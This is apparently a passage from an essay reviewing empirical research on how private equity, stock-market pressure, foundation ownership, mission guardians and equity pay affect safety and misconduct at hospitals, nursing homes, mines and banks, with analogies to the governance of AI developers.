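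Death rates miss many lapses in hospital care, because these injure patients without killing them. Kannan, Bruch and Song (2023), in *Changes in Hospital Adverse Events and Patient Outcomes*, counted falls, infections and other harms that began during a hospital stay. They compared 662,095 Medicare stays at 51 hospitals that private equity funds bought with about 4.2 million stays at 259 matched hospitals, up to three years before and after each purchase. Harms at the purchased hospitals rose by 4.6 per 10,000 stays relative to the matched hospitals, an increase of 25.4%.

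Infections from central lines, which are tubes that doctors place in a large vein, rose by 37.7% per stay even though the hospitals placed 16.2% fewer lines. Taken together, these figures imply that infections per line rose by roughly

1.377 ÷ 0.838 − 1 = 0.64,

or 64%. Surgical infections doubled at the purchased hospitals, but there were too few operations to rule out chance. Kannan and colleagues suggest that staff cuts may explain the rise in harms, since earlier research found such cuts after private equity purchases. They also caution that funds do not choose hospitals at random, so the purchases may not have caused the increase.

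Deaths in hospital fell slightly after the purchases, but the difference had disappeared by 30 days after discharge. The purchased hospitals were treating slightly younger patients. They were also transferring more patients to other hospitals, so some deaths may have happened elsewhere.

Other studies of private equity in medicine found no harm or even some benefit. *Association Between Hospital Private Equity Acquisition and Outcomes of Acute Medical Conditions* (Cerullo, Yang and colleagues, 2022) examined more than 21 million Medicare patients with five conditions. Private equity acquisition was associated with a 30-day death rate 1.4 percentage points lower among heart attack patients, and with no significant difference for the other conditions. *Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations* (Dixit, Philips and colleagues, 2026) found no meaningful change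 in hospital admissions and a modest fall in emergency visits after funds bought primary care practices.

A hospital can also change whom it serves. Jiao (2025), in *The Impact of Private Equity Hospital Acquisitions on Maternal Health*, compared 66 hospitals bought by private equity firms with 290 matched ones. The share of births to patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, fell by 12% at the purchased hospitals. A hospital's quality figures do not include women who give birth elsewhere. For an organisation whose mission is to serve everyone, losing such patients could be a failure even if care for the remaining ones improved.

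The most serious findings come from nursing homes. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) covers about 12,400 for-profit nursing homes between 2000 and 2017, of which private equity funds bought 1,674. The study measured deaths among 4.2 million short-stay Medicare patients, during the stay or within 90 days afterwards. An ordinary before-and-after comparison with other homes showed the death rate rising by only 0.3 percentage points, or about 2%, after a private equity purchase.

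But the purchased homes had started to take healthier patients, which can hide worse care. Suppose half of a home's patients have a 10% chance of dying and half have a 20% chance, so that 15% die on average. After the sale, care deteriorates and the chances rise to 11% and 22%, but two-thirds of the patients now come from the healthier group. The home's death rate becomes

⅔ × 11% + ⅓ × 22% = 14.7%.

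The rate has fallen, although every kind of patient is in more danger.

Gupta and colleagues used distance to separate the effect of a nursing home from the health of its patients. People tend to choose a home close to where they live, and living near a fund-owned home has little to do with how ill they are. The researchers estimated an 11% increase in deaths, though some patients were unaffected or did slightly better. Their method only partly corrects for how funds chose which homes to buy. An earlier study of five chains in Ohio found little evidence that quality declined, but it did not look at deaths.

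Since the comparison homes were also for-profit, the profit motive alone can't explain the difference. After a purchase, nursing assistants, who provide most of the daily care, spent 3% fewer hours per patient. The homes' interest payments more than tripled, and their rent and fees to the fund rose too. Their reported profit did not change, so someone looking only at profit could have missed both the extra payments to lenders and investors and the reduction in care.

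### Injuries at listed companies

Outside owners can pressure a company without buying all of it. Analysts forecast listed companies' profits, and a company's share price can drop sharply if its profit falls even slightly short of the forecast. For a company with 10 million shares, a shortfall of one cent per share is only $100,000, and postponing some safety training might be enough to cover it.

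Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, found more injuries at companies that had just met or barely beaten their forecasts. The data covered 868 companies, according to their article *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (reposted by MEC&F Expert Engineers, 2017). OHS Insider reported that about one worker in 24 was injured at the companies that narrowly met their forecasts, compared with one in 27 at the others.

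Companies that narrowly met their forecasts had more injuries than companies that missed them, which suggests that poor finances alone don't explain the injuries. Among the companies that narrowly met their forecasts, injuries were higher at those that had cut discretionary spending or increased workers' output, which is consistent with managers sacrificing safety to reach the target. However, the study did not examine ownership changes, and companies close to their targets may differ from others in many ways.

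If pressure from the stock market causes injuries, taking a company private should reduce them. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, tested this with listed American companies that private equity funds bought between 1997 and 2007. They linked 244 of these companies to injury records, though the final sample was smaller, and matched each workplace with up to five others of similar size in the same industry.

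Over the four years after a buyout, annual injuries fell by 0.74 to 1.00 per 100 employees, or 11% to 15%, relative to the matched workplaces. Government inspectors who arrived unannounced also found fewer violations, and their chance of finding a serious one fell by 22% or 29%, depending on the comparison group. This suggests that companies were preventing injuries, not just failing to report them.

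Injuries did not fall in the same way after buyouts of companies that were already private. Among the listed companies, injuries fell more at those that many analysts had followed and at those whose big shareholders had traded frequently. Cohn and colleagues think relief from short-term pressure may explain this, but they call the conclusion speculative because these companies could differ in other ways. Executives they interviewed also described closer monitoring after the buyouts, sometimes including safety.

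Analysts may also do some good. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* (2021) finds lower injury rates at companies covered by more analysts, and more discussion of safety on their investor calls. The same analysts could discourage obvious neglect while tempting managers, through their forecasts, to make smaller cuts to safety.

Gilje and Wittry (2021), in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, studied the opposite change, from private to listed ownership, in 4,257 American coal mines. They compared the same mine under different owners. When a listed company bought a mine, or the mine's owner went public, coal output per hour rose by 13.2%. Violations that inspectors thought unlikely to cause an accident rose by 57%, but more dangerous violations did not clearly increase.

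Deaths rose too, by about 0.1 per mine per year, against an average of 0.022 across the whole sample. Only 68 of the 1,411 owners were ever listed, and deaths are rare, so the direction of this result is more reliable than its size. It may seem odd that deaths would rise when only the less likely hazards had become more common, but small risks accumulate. If a mine has 50 lapses and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of killing someone during the year, the chance of at least one fatal accident is

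1 − 0.999⁵⁰ = 4.9%.

With 78 such lapses, about 57% more, it is 7.5%. This shows how a company could become much more dangerous without doing anything reckless, though it would not account for the whole increase in deaths. An AI developer that shortened dozens of routine checks could become more dangerous in the same way, and each decision would look reasonable on its own.

Private mine owners seem to have been more careful partly because they lived nearby. The differences between listed and private ownership appeared only at mines close to the company's headquarters, where private owners were more likely to know the miners. Employee owners are even closer to the danger, and Rutgers (2024) links employee ownership with a safety improvement about as large as that associated with a union. Neither result applies easily to AI, because the people a model harms may be strangers to the developer's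 owners and staff.

### Why the results differ, and what AI developers share

Debt is part of the explanation. Cohn and Wardlaw (2013), in *The Effect of Firm Finances on Workplace Safety*, found that injuries increase with a company's debt, rise after an unexpected loss of cash and fall after an unexpected gain. Injuries fell less after buyouts that used more debt, and the quality of care declined most at nursing homes with heavy liabilities. But debt can't be the whole explanation, since buyouts usually add a lot of it and injuries still fell on average.

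OpenAI's commitments for chips and data centres, though not all debt, could have a similar effect because suppliers expect payment whether or not a model has passed its safety tests. Anthropic has also been losing money. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI unit are less exposed to this pressure because their parent companies make large profits from advertising.

The owner's time horizon also matters, but only relative to how long neglect takes to cause visible harm. Injuries began to fall in the second year after a buyout, early enough to benefit a fund that sells after five years. Companies whose injury rates fell further were more likely to return to the stock market, which is usually the most profitable way for a fund to sell. A fund would have much less reason to prevent harm that appeared after ten years, as harm from neglected safety research might.

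Managers of listed mining companies probably had an even shorter time horizon. The rise in violations and productivity occurred only in years when coal prices were falling. Gilje and Wittry reason that shareholders cannot easily tell whether poor results are due to the manager or the market, and that managers who fear dismissal therefore cut corners to improve their results.

Four of the five AI developers now belong to listed companies or are listed themselves, so analysts' forecasts could put similar pressure on them. But fear of dismissal should be weaker, because outside shareholders control none of them. A falling share price could still hurt a developer that needs to sell new shares or pays its staff in stock.

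Customers can restrain a new owner if they notice worse quality and can go elsewhere. Cohn and colleagues cite research showing that restaurants' health ratings improved after private equity purchases. Nursing home patients exert much less pressure because they tend to go to the nearest home, and demand hardly responds to published quality ratings. The government provides 75% of the average home's revenue, and quality fell mainly at homes that relied more heavily on Medicare. Gupta and colleagues also cite a study in which private equity ownership improved nurse staffing in competitive markets and worsened it in concentrated ones.

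Under almost any owner, competition among AI developers should protect the qualities customers can judge for themselves. But it offers little protection against rare dangers, and a developer that spends an extra month looking for them may lose business to one that doesn't.

Regulation can offset some of this by making harm expensive. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), the link between injuries and profit forecasts was weaker in heavily unionised industries and in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation. It was also weaker at companies with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk.

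Inspectors visit every underground coal mine in the United States at least four times a year. When the government closed or moved inspection offices, leaving some mines much further from their inspectors, violations and productivity rose at listed companies' mines but not at private ones. Medicare reduces payments to hospitals with many hospital-acquired harms, but this penalty did not stop those harms from increasing after private equity firms bought hospitals.

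No American agency inspects AI developers on a regular schedule, as mines are inspected, and members of the public harmed by a model have no equivalent of workers' compensation. The coal results suggest that these gaps matter most at developers whose owners are dispersed and far from the harm. AI developers already sell to governments, which gives officials some leverage, but these contracts would encourage caution only if officials made purchases conditional on developers' safety records.

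## Companies controlled by foundations and mission guardians

Charitable foundations have controlled some of northern Europe's largest companies for generations. In Denmark, the Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints most of the directors of the drug maker Novo Nordisk, which also has public shareholders. The Carlsberg Foundation controls the brewer Carlsberg in a similar way, and Germany's Carl Zeiss Foundation owns the optics company Zeiss outright. *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (2025) groups Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg with OpenAI and Anthropic. The two Danish companies are good evidence that a business can thrive without outside shareholders in charge, but their foundations seldom have to choose between the mission and profits.

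### Industrial foundations

A founder usually creates an industrial foundation by giving it shares in an existing company, sometimes because no heir is willing or able to take over. *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) explains that the charter typically makes owning the company the foundation's most important task. Nobody can demand dividends from the foundation for personal gain, and later generations of the family cannot profit by selling the shares it holds.

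Some founders also separated income from control. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) gives the example of Bosch, where a charitable foundation holds about 94% of the equity without control rights and a separate trust casts 93% of the votes. Anthropic's trust also has votes without income, but unlike Anthropic, Bosch has no outside investors who might object to how its trust votes.

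Thomsen and colleagues compared 394 foundation-owned Danish firms with about 50,000 other companies a year between 2003 and 2012. The table shows the differences after adjusting for size, profitability and industry, for firms that had not lost money the year before.

| Foundation-owned firms | Compared with all other firms | Compared with other large firms | Compared with family firms |
|---|---|---|---|
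| Odds of closing or disappearing in a merger | 36% lower | 58% lower | No clear difference |
| Managers leaving each year | 0.07 fewer per firm | 0.08 fewer | 0.03 fewer |
| Share of assets financed by equity instead of debt | 11 points higher | 8 points higher | 6 points higher |

Foundation-owned firms borrow less and keep their managers longer, but family firms are fairly similar. Some of the benefit probably comes from having any committed long-term owner. The foundations were also less patient after a loss. In that case the difference in departures from other firms, per firm per year, was

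−0.070 + 0.086 = +0.016,

so their managers were about as likely to leave as anyone else's. Compared with family firms, they were more likely to leave. Thomsen and colleagues suggest that owner-managers find it hard to replace themselves or their relatives.

Thomsen and colleagues found that 30% of foundation-owned firms survive beyond 40 years, compared with 10% of other firms. They acknowledge that part of this gap arises because founders give foundations companies that have already succeeded. Suppose a third of all firms reach age 20, and 30% of those reach 40. Then only 10% of all firms reach 40, but 30% of those that a foundation receives at age 20 will do so, even if the foundation makes no difference. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) disclosed in *Corrigendum* that nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, helped to fund the research.

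Foundation control doesn't seem to cost other shareholders much. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, a study of Danish companies between 1996 and 1999, found that foundation-controlled companies did no worse on the stock market than others. Eldar and Ørberg's *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* helps explain why by distinguishing nonprofits that control a business for its income from those that control it to make it follow a social mission. The Novo Nordisk Foundation is mainly the first kind. It funds medical research from the company's profits, so its interests are much the same as other shareholders'. The OpenAI Foundation also gains from profit, but its mission may require it to stop a profitable release.

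These foundations also seldom have to compete for capital, since a profitable brewer, for example, can pay for a new plant out of its earnings. Thomsen and colleagues warn that foundation-owned firms may find outside capital expensive once they need more than the foundation can provide, because they are unwilling to dilute its stake. OpenAI and Anthropic have needed far more capital than a foundation could provide from the start, so the Danish record offers little evidence about whether nonprofit control can survive repeated fundraising.

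### Hershey's cancelled sale

The Milton Hershey School Trust holds roughly 80% of the votes at the Hershey chocolate company and appoints all its directors. The trustees choose their own successors and use the income to support a school. In July 2002 they announced they were exploring a sale of the company because too much of the school's wealth depended on one stock.

Many people in Hershey, Pennsylvania, feared for their jobs and their town. The state's attorney general, who supervised charities and was running for governor, persuaded a court to halt the sale. In September the trustees gave up. The law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff, whose 2008 article Fried and Reiter cite, estimated that the announcement of the sale had raised Hershey's share price by more than 25%, allowing for the wider market, and that the cancellation lowered the price by nearly 12%.

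The Hershey trustees had enough votes to sell the company, but Pennsylvania's attorney general stopped them. He was protecting the town more than the trust's beneficiary, a school that Klick and Sitkoff thought would have benefited from a sale. The attorneys general of California and Delaware oversee the OpenAI Foundation and could similarly restrain directors who wanted to abandon its mission. But elected officials have their own priorities, and the concessions California obtained in 2025 included keeping the company in the state.

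### Ben & Jerry's and its parent companies

When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to let an independent board protect the brand's social mission. Nine of the eleven directors chose their own successors, and Unilever could not remove them. The board directed corporate giving and could block any use of the trademark that it reasonably considered inconsistent with the brand's integrity. Unilever controlled finance and operations and appointed the chief executive, to whom all staff reported.

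For about two decades the two sides kept their quarrels private. According to the board, its objections stopped Unilever from closing a factory in Vermont in 2008. Then, in July 2021, the board decided not to renew the licence of Avi Zinger, who made the ice cream in Israel and also sold it in the West Bank. In the public announcement, the chief executive added a promise that the brand would stay in Israel. The board had not agreed to that promise and sent its own statement to NBC.

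At least half a dozen American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and Zinger sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled with him by giving him the rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the West Bank indefinitely. The board sued Unilever, settled that December, and sued again in 2024, alleging that Unilever had blocked donations and public statements about Israel and Gaza.

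Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation in June 2025, saying its trustees had resisted an audit. In December it completed the spin-off of its ice-cream business as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum imposed a nine-year term limit on Ben & Jerry's board, which disqualified the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two other independent directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the parent company's two appointees.

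On 21 August 2026 a federal judge dismissed major parts of the lawsuit (Claims Journal, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*, 2026), but claims about payments and governance survived (Inklebarger, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*, 2026). Days later Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace the charitable foundation. The co-founder Ben Cohen argues that the company added the directors improperly, while a spokeswoman says the appointments follow the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, 2026). In September, Magnum accused Mittal of "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" conduct (Claims Journal, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*, 2026).

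By then the parent companies had won most of what they wanted. The ice cream was still on sale in Israel, the old directors were gone, and the court had dismissed much of their case.

### The argument that guardians backfire

Fried and Reiter use the term "self-appointed mission guardians" for people who choose their own successors and can override investors to decide how much profit to give up for a mission. They count only companies with profit-seeking investors and a mission that sharply conflicts with those investors' interests, which leaves only Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Bosch doesn't qualify because it has no such investors, and Novo Nordisk and Hershey don't because their controlling bodies need the company to make money.

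Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may do too much, whereas the usual criticism, as in the theory of amoral drift, is that they will do too little. Investors cannot remove guardians, and no pay scheme can reward success at something as open-ended as benefiting humanity. Guardians may therefore cause "double trouble" by harming investors and achieving the opposite of their mission. At Ben & Jerry's, the directors tried to end sales in the West Bank, and Zinger ended up with permanent rights. At OpenAI, the board tried to dismiss Altman in 2023, but he stayed in charge, and most of the directors and several safety-minded researchers eventually left.

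Fried and Reiter think this could happen again at OpenAI, because the 2025 restructuring left investors unable to remove the guardians. They doubt it will happen soon, since the current directors seem less confrontational, but directors and circumstances change over decades. They consider the risk much lower at Anthropic, where a large enough majority of shareholders can end the trust's powers. Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that he expects guardians to back off if investors strongly object. He and Reiter accept that the shareholders' power also makes Anthropic's guardians more likely to do too little.

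The argument identifies a real danger, but two failures among three companies cannot establish how common it is. Ben & Jerry's is also weaker evidence of "double trouble" than it first appears. Zinger had been selling the ice cream since the late 1980s, and without the board's intervention he would probably have continued under a renewed licence. The intervention strengthened his legal position, but mainly it failed to change anything. Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value around that time, but it had also just published disappointing results. Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper discusses, though he discloses this.

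Hershey also fits Fried and Reiter's account less well than they suggest. They expect only minor conflict there because the trust needs income from the company, but the cancelled sale cost the other shareholders a large gain, even though the trustees had wanted to sell.

### The defence of guardians

Defenders of mission guardians can read the Ben & Jerry's dispute as evidence that the guardians had too little power. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024) blames the lack of any check on a parent company whose motives differ from its subsidiary's. Unilever controlled the staff, the money and the assets, so it could respond to the board's decision by giving the Israeli business away. On this view, a board with real control of the company might have achieved its aim, or realized early on that it could not and compromised.

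Hwang and Lund (2025) argue in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* that a shared purpose helps to explain why many businesses without shareholder control survive and even thrive. If they are right, guardians do not have to supervise everything, because staff who believe in the mission will do much to uphold it themselves. However, the staff revolt at OpenAI in 2023 showed that guardians cannot always rely on this.

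The best reply to Fried and Reiter is that harm to investors may be worth it. Return to the $50 billion company whose accident would cause $200 billion of damage. If guardians destroy the whole company, and doing so has probability p of preventing the accident, the expected benefit in billions is

200p − 50,

which is positive when p is above 25%. Ice cream could never justify such a loss, but a dangerous AI system might. Fried and Reiter say themselves that they don't know whether OpenAI's arrangement is good for society.

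They answer that p may be small. If one developer's guardians stop a project, its engineers can take the work to a rival, and companies without guardians can seize the opportunity. This seems to me the main point of disagreement, because the rest of the argument depends on it. Guardians are very valuable if stopping a project prevents the danger, but worth very little if the danger just moves to another company.

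The lawyers who helped design Anthropic's trust accept that guardians can go wrong. In a passage that Fried and Reiter quote, they describe the shareholders' power to change the trust as "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees. The majority needed to use this power grows over time, because the lawyers expect the need for commitment to increase as the technology becomes more powerful. Shareholders can therefore correct a bad design more easily in the early years, but they might also use the power while the company is still deciding how cautious to be.

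### When guardians have kept control

Guardians have lasted longest where they did not depend on someone else's money. Danish foundations get most of their income from dividends paid by companies that can finance themselves. The charitable foundation at Ben & Jerry's relied on about $5 million a year from the company, and in July 2026 it said that its operations were at risk without that funding (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*). Guardians with their own secure incomes can still lose control if the company has to satisfy new investors every year.

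Mission guardians also need the power to replace managers. The Novo Nordisk Foundation and the Hershey Trust can do this through the directors they appoint. The board of Ben & Jerry's could veto some of the chief executive's decisions but could not dismiss him, so it had to rely on publicity and lawsuits. Even the legal power to dismiss a chief executive may not be enough. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 but agreed within days to reinstate him.

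Guardians who work closely with managers learn more but may also start to think like them. Hansmann and Thomsen, in *Managerial Distance and Virtual*, found that foundation-owned companies performed better when the foundation's board kept more distance from management. Their data covered 121 Danish companies between 2003 and 2008, according to Tinbergen Institute's *ACLE Law & Economics Seminars Amsterdam* (2012). Almost all of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, whereas none of Anthropic's trustees sat on that company's board in early 2026. The Danish result supports Anthropic's arrangement, but it concerns financial performance, which a distant board can follow through the accounts. Judging whether a model is safe may require much closer contact with the people who test it.

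Finally, managers have to believe that the guardians will act. In October 2025 Novo Nordisk's chair and six other directors announced that they would leave after the foundation demanded more extensive changes to the board than they wanted. The foundation had a clear reason to intervene, because the company had been losing ground to a competitor and its share price had fallen sharply. The higher turnover of managers after losses at Danish firms is also consistent with guardians acting when financial results are poor. Guardians at an AI developer may have to act when revenue is growing and the only warning is a test result that experts disagree about.

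## Experiments and company data on equity, vesting and deferred pay

Employees are usually the first to see a warning that consists of one ambiguous test result, and at AI developers they often hold shares in the company. Researchers have studied how share-based pay and bonuses affect behaviour at ordinary listed companies and banks. A few counted injuries, but most measured investment, misleading accounts or bad loans, so their results apply to safety only by analogy.

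### Shares about to vest

A chief executive's incentive to cut research can depend less on her total stake in the company than on how much of it she is about to sell. Suppose she plans to sell 100,000 shares that vest this quarter. Cancelling a research project would raise this year's profit and lift the share price by $1 now, but the price would be $3 lower in three years, when investors notice what the company failed to develop. She would gain $100,000 on the shares she sells. If she also had to keep 20,000 shares for three years, she would lose $60,000 on those and still come out ahead. If she had to keep 100,000, she would lose $300,000, so she would let the project continue.

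It is hard to test whether executives cut investment because they plan to sell shares, since they choose when to sell. An executive who privately expects bad times may do both for that reason. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2016), in *Equity Vesting and Investment*, therefore looked at how much of a chief executive's equity vested in each quarter, whether or not she sold it. Vesting dates mostly depend on grants made several years earlier, when the board could hardly have known what opportunities the company would have in a given quarter.

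The study covered 26,724 quarters of data on American chief executives and their companies. When more equity vested, spending on research and equipment grew more slowly. An increase of one standard deviation in vesting equity was associated with a fall in investment of about $1.8 million a year at a median-sized company, or 11% of the average rate of investment. Companies where more equity vested were also more likely to issue optimistic profit guidance and to beat analysts' forecasts narrowly, the pattern that Caskey and Ozel linked to workplace injuries.

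The result has other possible explanations. Boards might have timed grants to vest when they expected few good projects. But the result held for grants at least two years old, and few boards can forecast a single quarter that far ahead. The cancelled projects might also have been wasteful. Edmans and colleagues found no accompanying improvement in costs or sales growth, which makes a general efficiency drive less likely, but they could not observe whether the projects were good.

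Decisions to buy back shares or acquire another company are easier to judge, because researchers can follow the share price afterwards. *The Long-Term Consequences of Short-Term Incentives* (Edmans, Fang and Huang, 2022) did this for the years 2006 to 2015. An increase of one standard deviation in vesting equity raised the chance of a buyback in a given month by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 24.5%, and the chance of announcing an acquisition by 0.2 points, from 5.7%. The same increase was associated with lower returns in each of the following two years, by about 0.4 percentage points a year after a buyback and about 0.25 points a year after an acquisition.

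These effects are small, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that managers bought back company shares because the shares were cheap. The chief executives tended to sell their own shares shortly after using the company's money for buybacks.

In one example from the study, company insiders sold stock before the harm from an acquisition became apparent. The software company Bazaarvoice bought its main competitor, PowerReviews, in June 2012. Its share price rose above $20, and its officers and directors sold $90 million of stock. In January 2013 the US Department of Justice sued to undo the deal, and the price eventually fell below $7. The executives might have foreseen the lawsuit, since internal messages showed that they had wanted to eliminate their main competitor.

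The strongest evidence comes from a change in accounting rules. Companies faced a new charge against profits for unvested options, which they could avoid by letting the options vest early. Ladika and Sautner, in *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment*, studied 723 companies that did so. Early vesting reduced their chief executives' incentives from unvested equity by 78%. The companies chose to speed up vesting, but the year they did so depended largely on when their financial year ended. Those with later year-ends had to comply first and mostly acted in 2005, while the others mostly acted in 2006. Each group was more likely to cut investment in the year when most of its companies sped up vesting.

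Investment fell by $14 million at the median company. Over the next year its chief executive exercised 65% more options and sold most of the resulting shares. The cut was much larger than the $1.8 million in the earlier study, probably because these executives lost most of their long-term incentives at once. By contrast, in an ordinary quarter the average chief executive had about $785,000 of equity vesting and $5.7 million still unvested.

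Safety research would be an easy target for such cuts. A tender offer or the end of a lock-up could create the same temptation at an AI developer, but mainly for the few people who can move the share price. An ordinary engineer can't move it by cancelling her own project, though she might by reporting someone else's misconduct.

### Stock options and whistleblowing

A stock option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, so it loses value faster than the share when the price falls. An accountant might have vested options to buy 20,000 shares at $10 each. Her company's shares trade at $25 because its accounts are false, and they would be worth $12 if investors knew the truth. She makes $300,000 if she exercises her options before investors find out, but if she reports the fraud first, she makes $40,000 and may lose her job.

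*Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examines whether companies grant ordinary staff more options while misreporting. The sample was 663 companies that shareholders sued over alleged misreporting between 1996 and 2011. The averages below are from a summary by Posner (2016).

| Companies | Options granted to ordinary staff, as a share of all the company's shares |
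|---|---|
| Accused, before the misreporting | 2.17% |
| Accused, during the misreporting | 2.49% |
| Accused, after its discovery | 1.67% |
| Not accused | 1.62% |

The study also compared accused companies with one another. Companies where an employee blew the whistle had granted options on an average of 1.37% of their shares during the violation, compared with 2.44% at companies where nobody did. Call and colleagues think managers may have used options to discourage staff from speaking up. One of them, Shivaram Rajgopal, said in AthensCEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few* (2016) that even a small increase in stock-based incentives can make an employee less likely to report wrongdoing.

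But the companies may have granted the options for other reasons. An optimistic manager might both record sales too early and grant many options, and employees who share her optimism might see nothing to report. The accounting scholar Richard Sloan, in a published discussion of the study, calls the evidence largely circumstantial. He suggests that companies short of cash might have reason both to overstate their profits and to pay staff in options, and that options are a cheap way to pay when the shares are overpriced.

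The averages partly support both views. The accused companies were already granting 0.55 percentage points more than the others before the alleged misreporting began, almost two-thirds of the later gap of 0.87 points. Hush money can't easily explain that early gap, unless the misreporting started earlier than the lawsuits alleged, but it could explain the further rise. The drop after discovery fits both views, because an exposed company no longer has a secret to protect and its options are less attractive to staff. Call and colleagues accept that they could not observe employees' motives. They also could not study companies whose fraud never came to light, where any payment for silence worked best.

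*Rank and file equity compensation and earnings management* (Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western, 2019) tested Sloan's alternative explanations on a broader sample of 9,508 company-years from 2004 to 2016. Companies that gave ordinary staff more options did more to inflate their reported profits, for example by offering customers overly generous credit, and neither cash shortages nor overpriced shares explained the link. It was stronger at companies with fewer employees, which fits Kandel and Lazear's theory of peer pressure, and weaker at those with more independent boards. But it's impossible to tell from the study whether the staff or their managers inflated the profits.

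A reward for reporting might outweigh a financial incentive to stay silent. The US Securities and Exchange Commission now pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in eligible cases, but the programme began in August 2011, after nearly all the cases in the study by Call and colleagues. In an experiment by Rose, Brink and Norman (2018), reported in *The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards on Managers' Decisions*, restricted stock, which its holder cannot sell immediately, could make managers more willing to blow the whistle than ordinary stock did if the reward was large, but could discourage them otherwise. The Commission pays for evidence of securities violations, so an engineer who reported a dangerous but lawful release would normally get nothing.

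*Rank-and-File Employee Stock Options and Workplace Safety* (*Management Science*, 2025) finds that giving ordinary staff options lowers injury rates, apparently because people stay longer and cooperate more. The paper uses the same change in accounting rules to separate the effect of options from other differences between companies, and it rules out that staff had simply stopped reporting hazards.

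The two findings are compatible because the employees' incentives differ. A worker who insists on a guard rail protects herself and her colleagues, and a safer factory is probably more profitable too. The accountant who exposes fraud gives up money to protect investors she has never met. For staff at an AI developer, reporting a fault that would annoy customers is more like asking for the guard rail, while reporting a danger to strangers just before a profitable launch is more like exposing the fraud.

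### Loan officers and coin tosses

For *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper recruited experienced loan officers from Indian banks to assess real applications for small-business loans. A bank had already processed these applications, so the researchers knew which borrowers had repaid. The main results cover 206 officers and 14,369 decisions.

The researchers assigned pay schemes at random. Under the basic scheme, an officer earned 20 rupees for approving a loan that the borrower repaid, nothing for approving one that went bad, and 10 rupees for turning an application down. If she thought a borrower had a 40% chance of repaying, approval was worth

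0.4 × 20 = 8 rupees,

so she did better by declining. A second scheme rewarded her for every approval, whatever happened to the loan. A third paid for good loans and penalised bad ones.

Loan officers paid for volume made more loans of lower average quality, and profit per loan fell by up to 5% of the median loan's size, or about $320. Those who faced a penalty for bad loans studied applications more closely, and profit per loan rose by up to 3.5% of the median loan's size, or about $220. Officers paid for volume still rejected some applications, although approving them all would have maximised their earnings. Cole and colleagues take this as a sign that the officers cared about their reputations or careers.

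The officers also gave each application a score for credit risk. Those with a strong incentive to approve loans inflated their scores by as much as 0.3 standard deviations, even though the scores did not affect their pay and the staff running the experiment never reviewed them. They had no reason to deceive anyone, so they had probably persuaded themselves that the loans were safer. A bank that relied on their scores could have mistaken a worse set of loans for a safer one. This may be the most relevant result for AI developers, because people interpreting an unclear safety test could persuade themselves in the same way.

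Another experiment tested whether the culture of banking itself makes people less honest. In 2014 Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel Maréchal asked employees of a large international bank to toss a coin ten times in private and report the results, with up to $20 at stake on each toss. Half first answered questions about their jobs, and the others answered questions about everyday matters such as watching television. Nobody could catch an individual lying, but honest groups should report winning about half the time. The group that had not been thinking about work reported 51.6% wins and the other group 58.2%. If nobody misreported a win, the second figure means that people in that group turned a fraction m of their losing tosses into wins, where

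0.5 + 0.5m = 0.582,

so m is about 0.16, or one losing toss in six. Pay was the same for both groups, so the difference must have come from thinking about the job. According to Chicago Booth, the researchers proposed ethics training, a professional oath like the one doctors take and, most importantly, changes to the financial incentives that encourage dishonesty.

Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, repeated the experiment with other bankers and did not find the same effect. They approached 27 financial institutions, 14 of them investment banks, but only two commercial banks agreed to take part, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation*. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal replied that banks with a history of misconduct were probably less willing to let researchers test their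 staff. They may be right, but their own result came from one bank, so it would be unwise to apply it to the whole industry, let alone to AI developers. Surveys of AI staff about safety would face the same recruitment problem, since the companies with the worst cultures have the most reason to refuse.

### Large stakes and large gambles

Evidence from the 2008 financial crisis casts doubt on the common proposal to make executives careful by having them hold a lot of stock for a long time. *Bank CEO incentives and the credit crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2011) found that banks whose chief executives' interests were more closely aligned with shareholders' before the crisis did no better during it, with some evidence that they did worse. Larger cash bonuses and more options were not associated with worse performance. The chief executives had not sold their shares in anticipation of the crisis,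 and they lost enormous sums.

One interpretation is that the bankers misjudged the risk and their pay was not to blame. Someone who expects house prices to keep rising will buy mortgages even when much of her own money is at stake.

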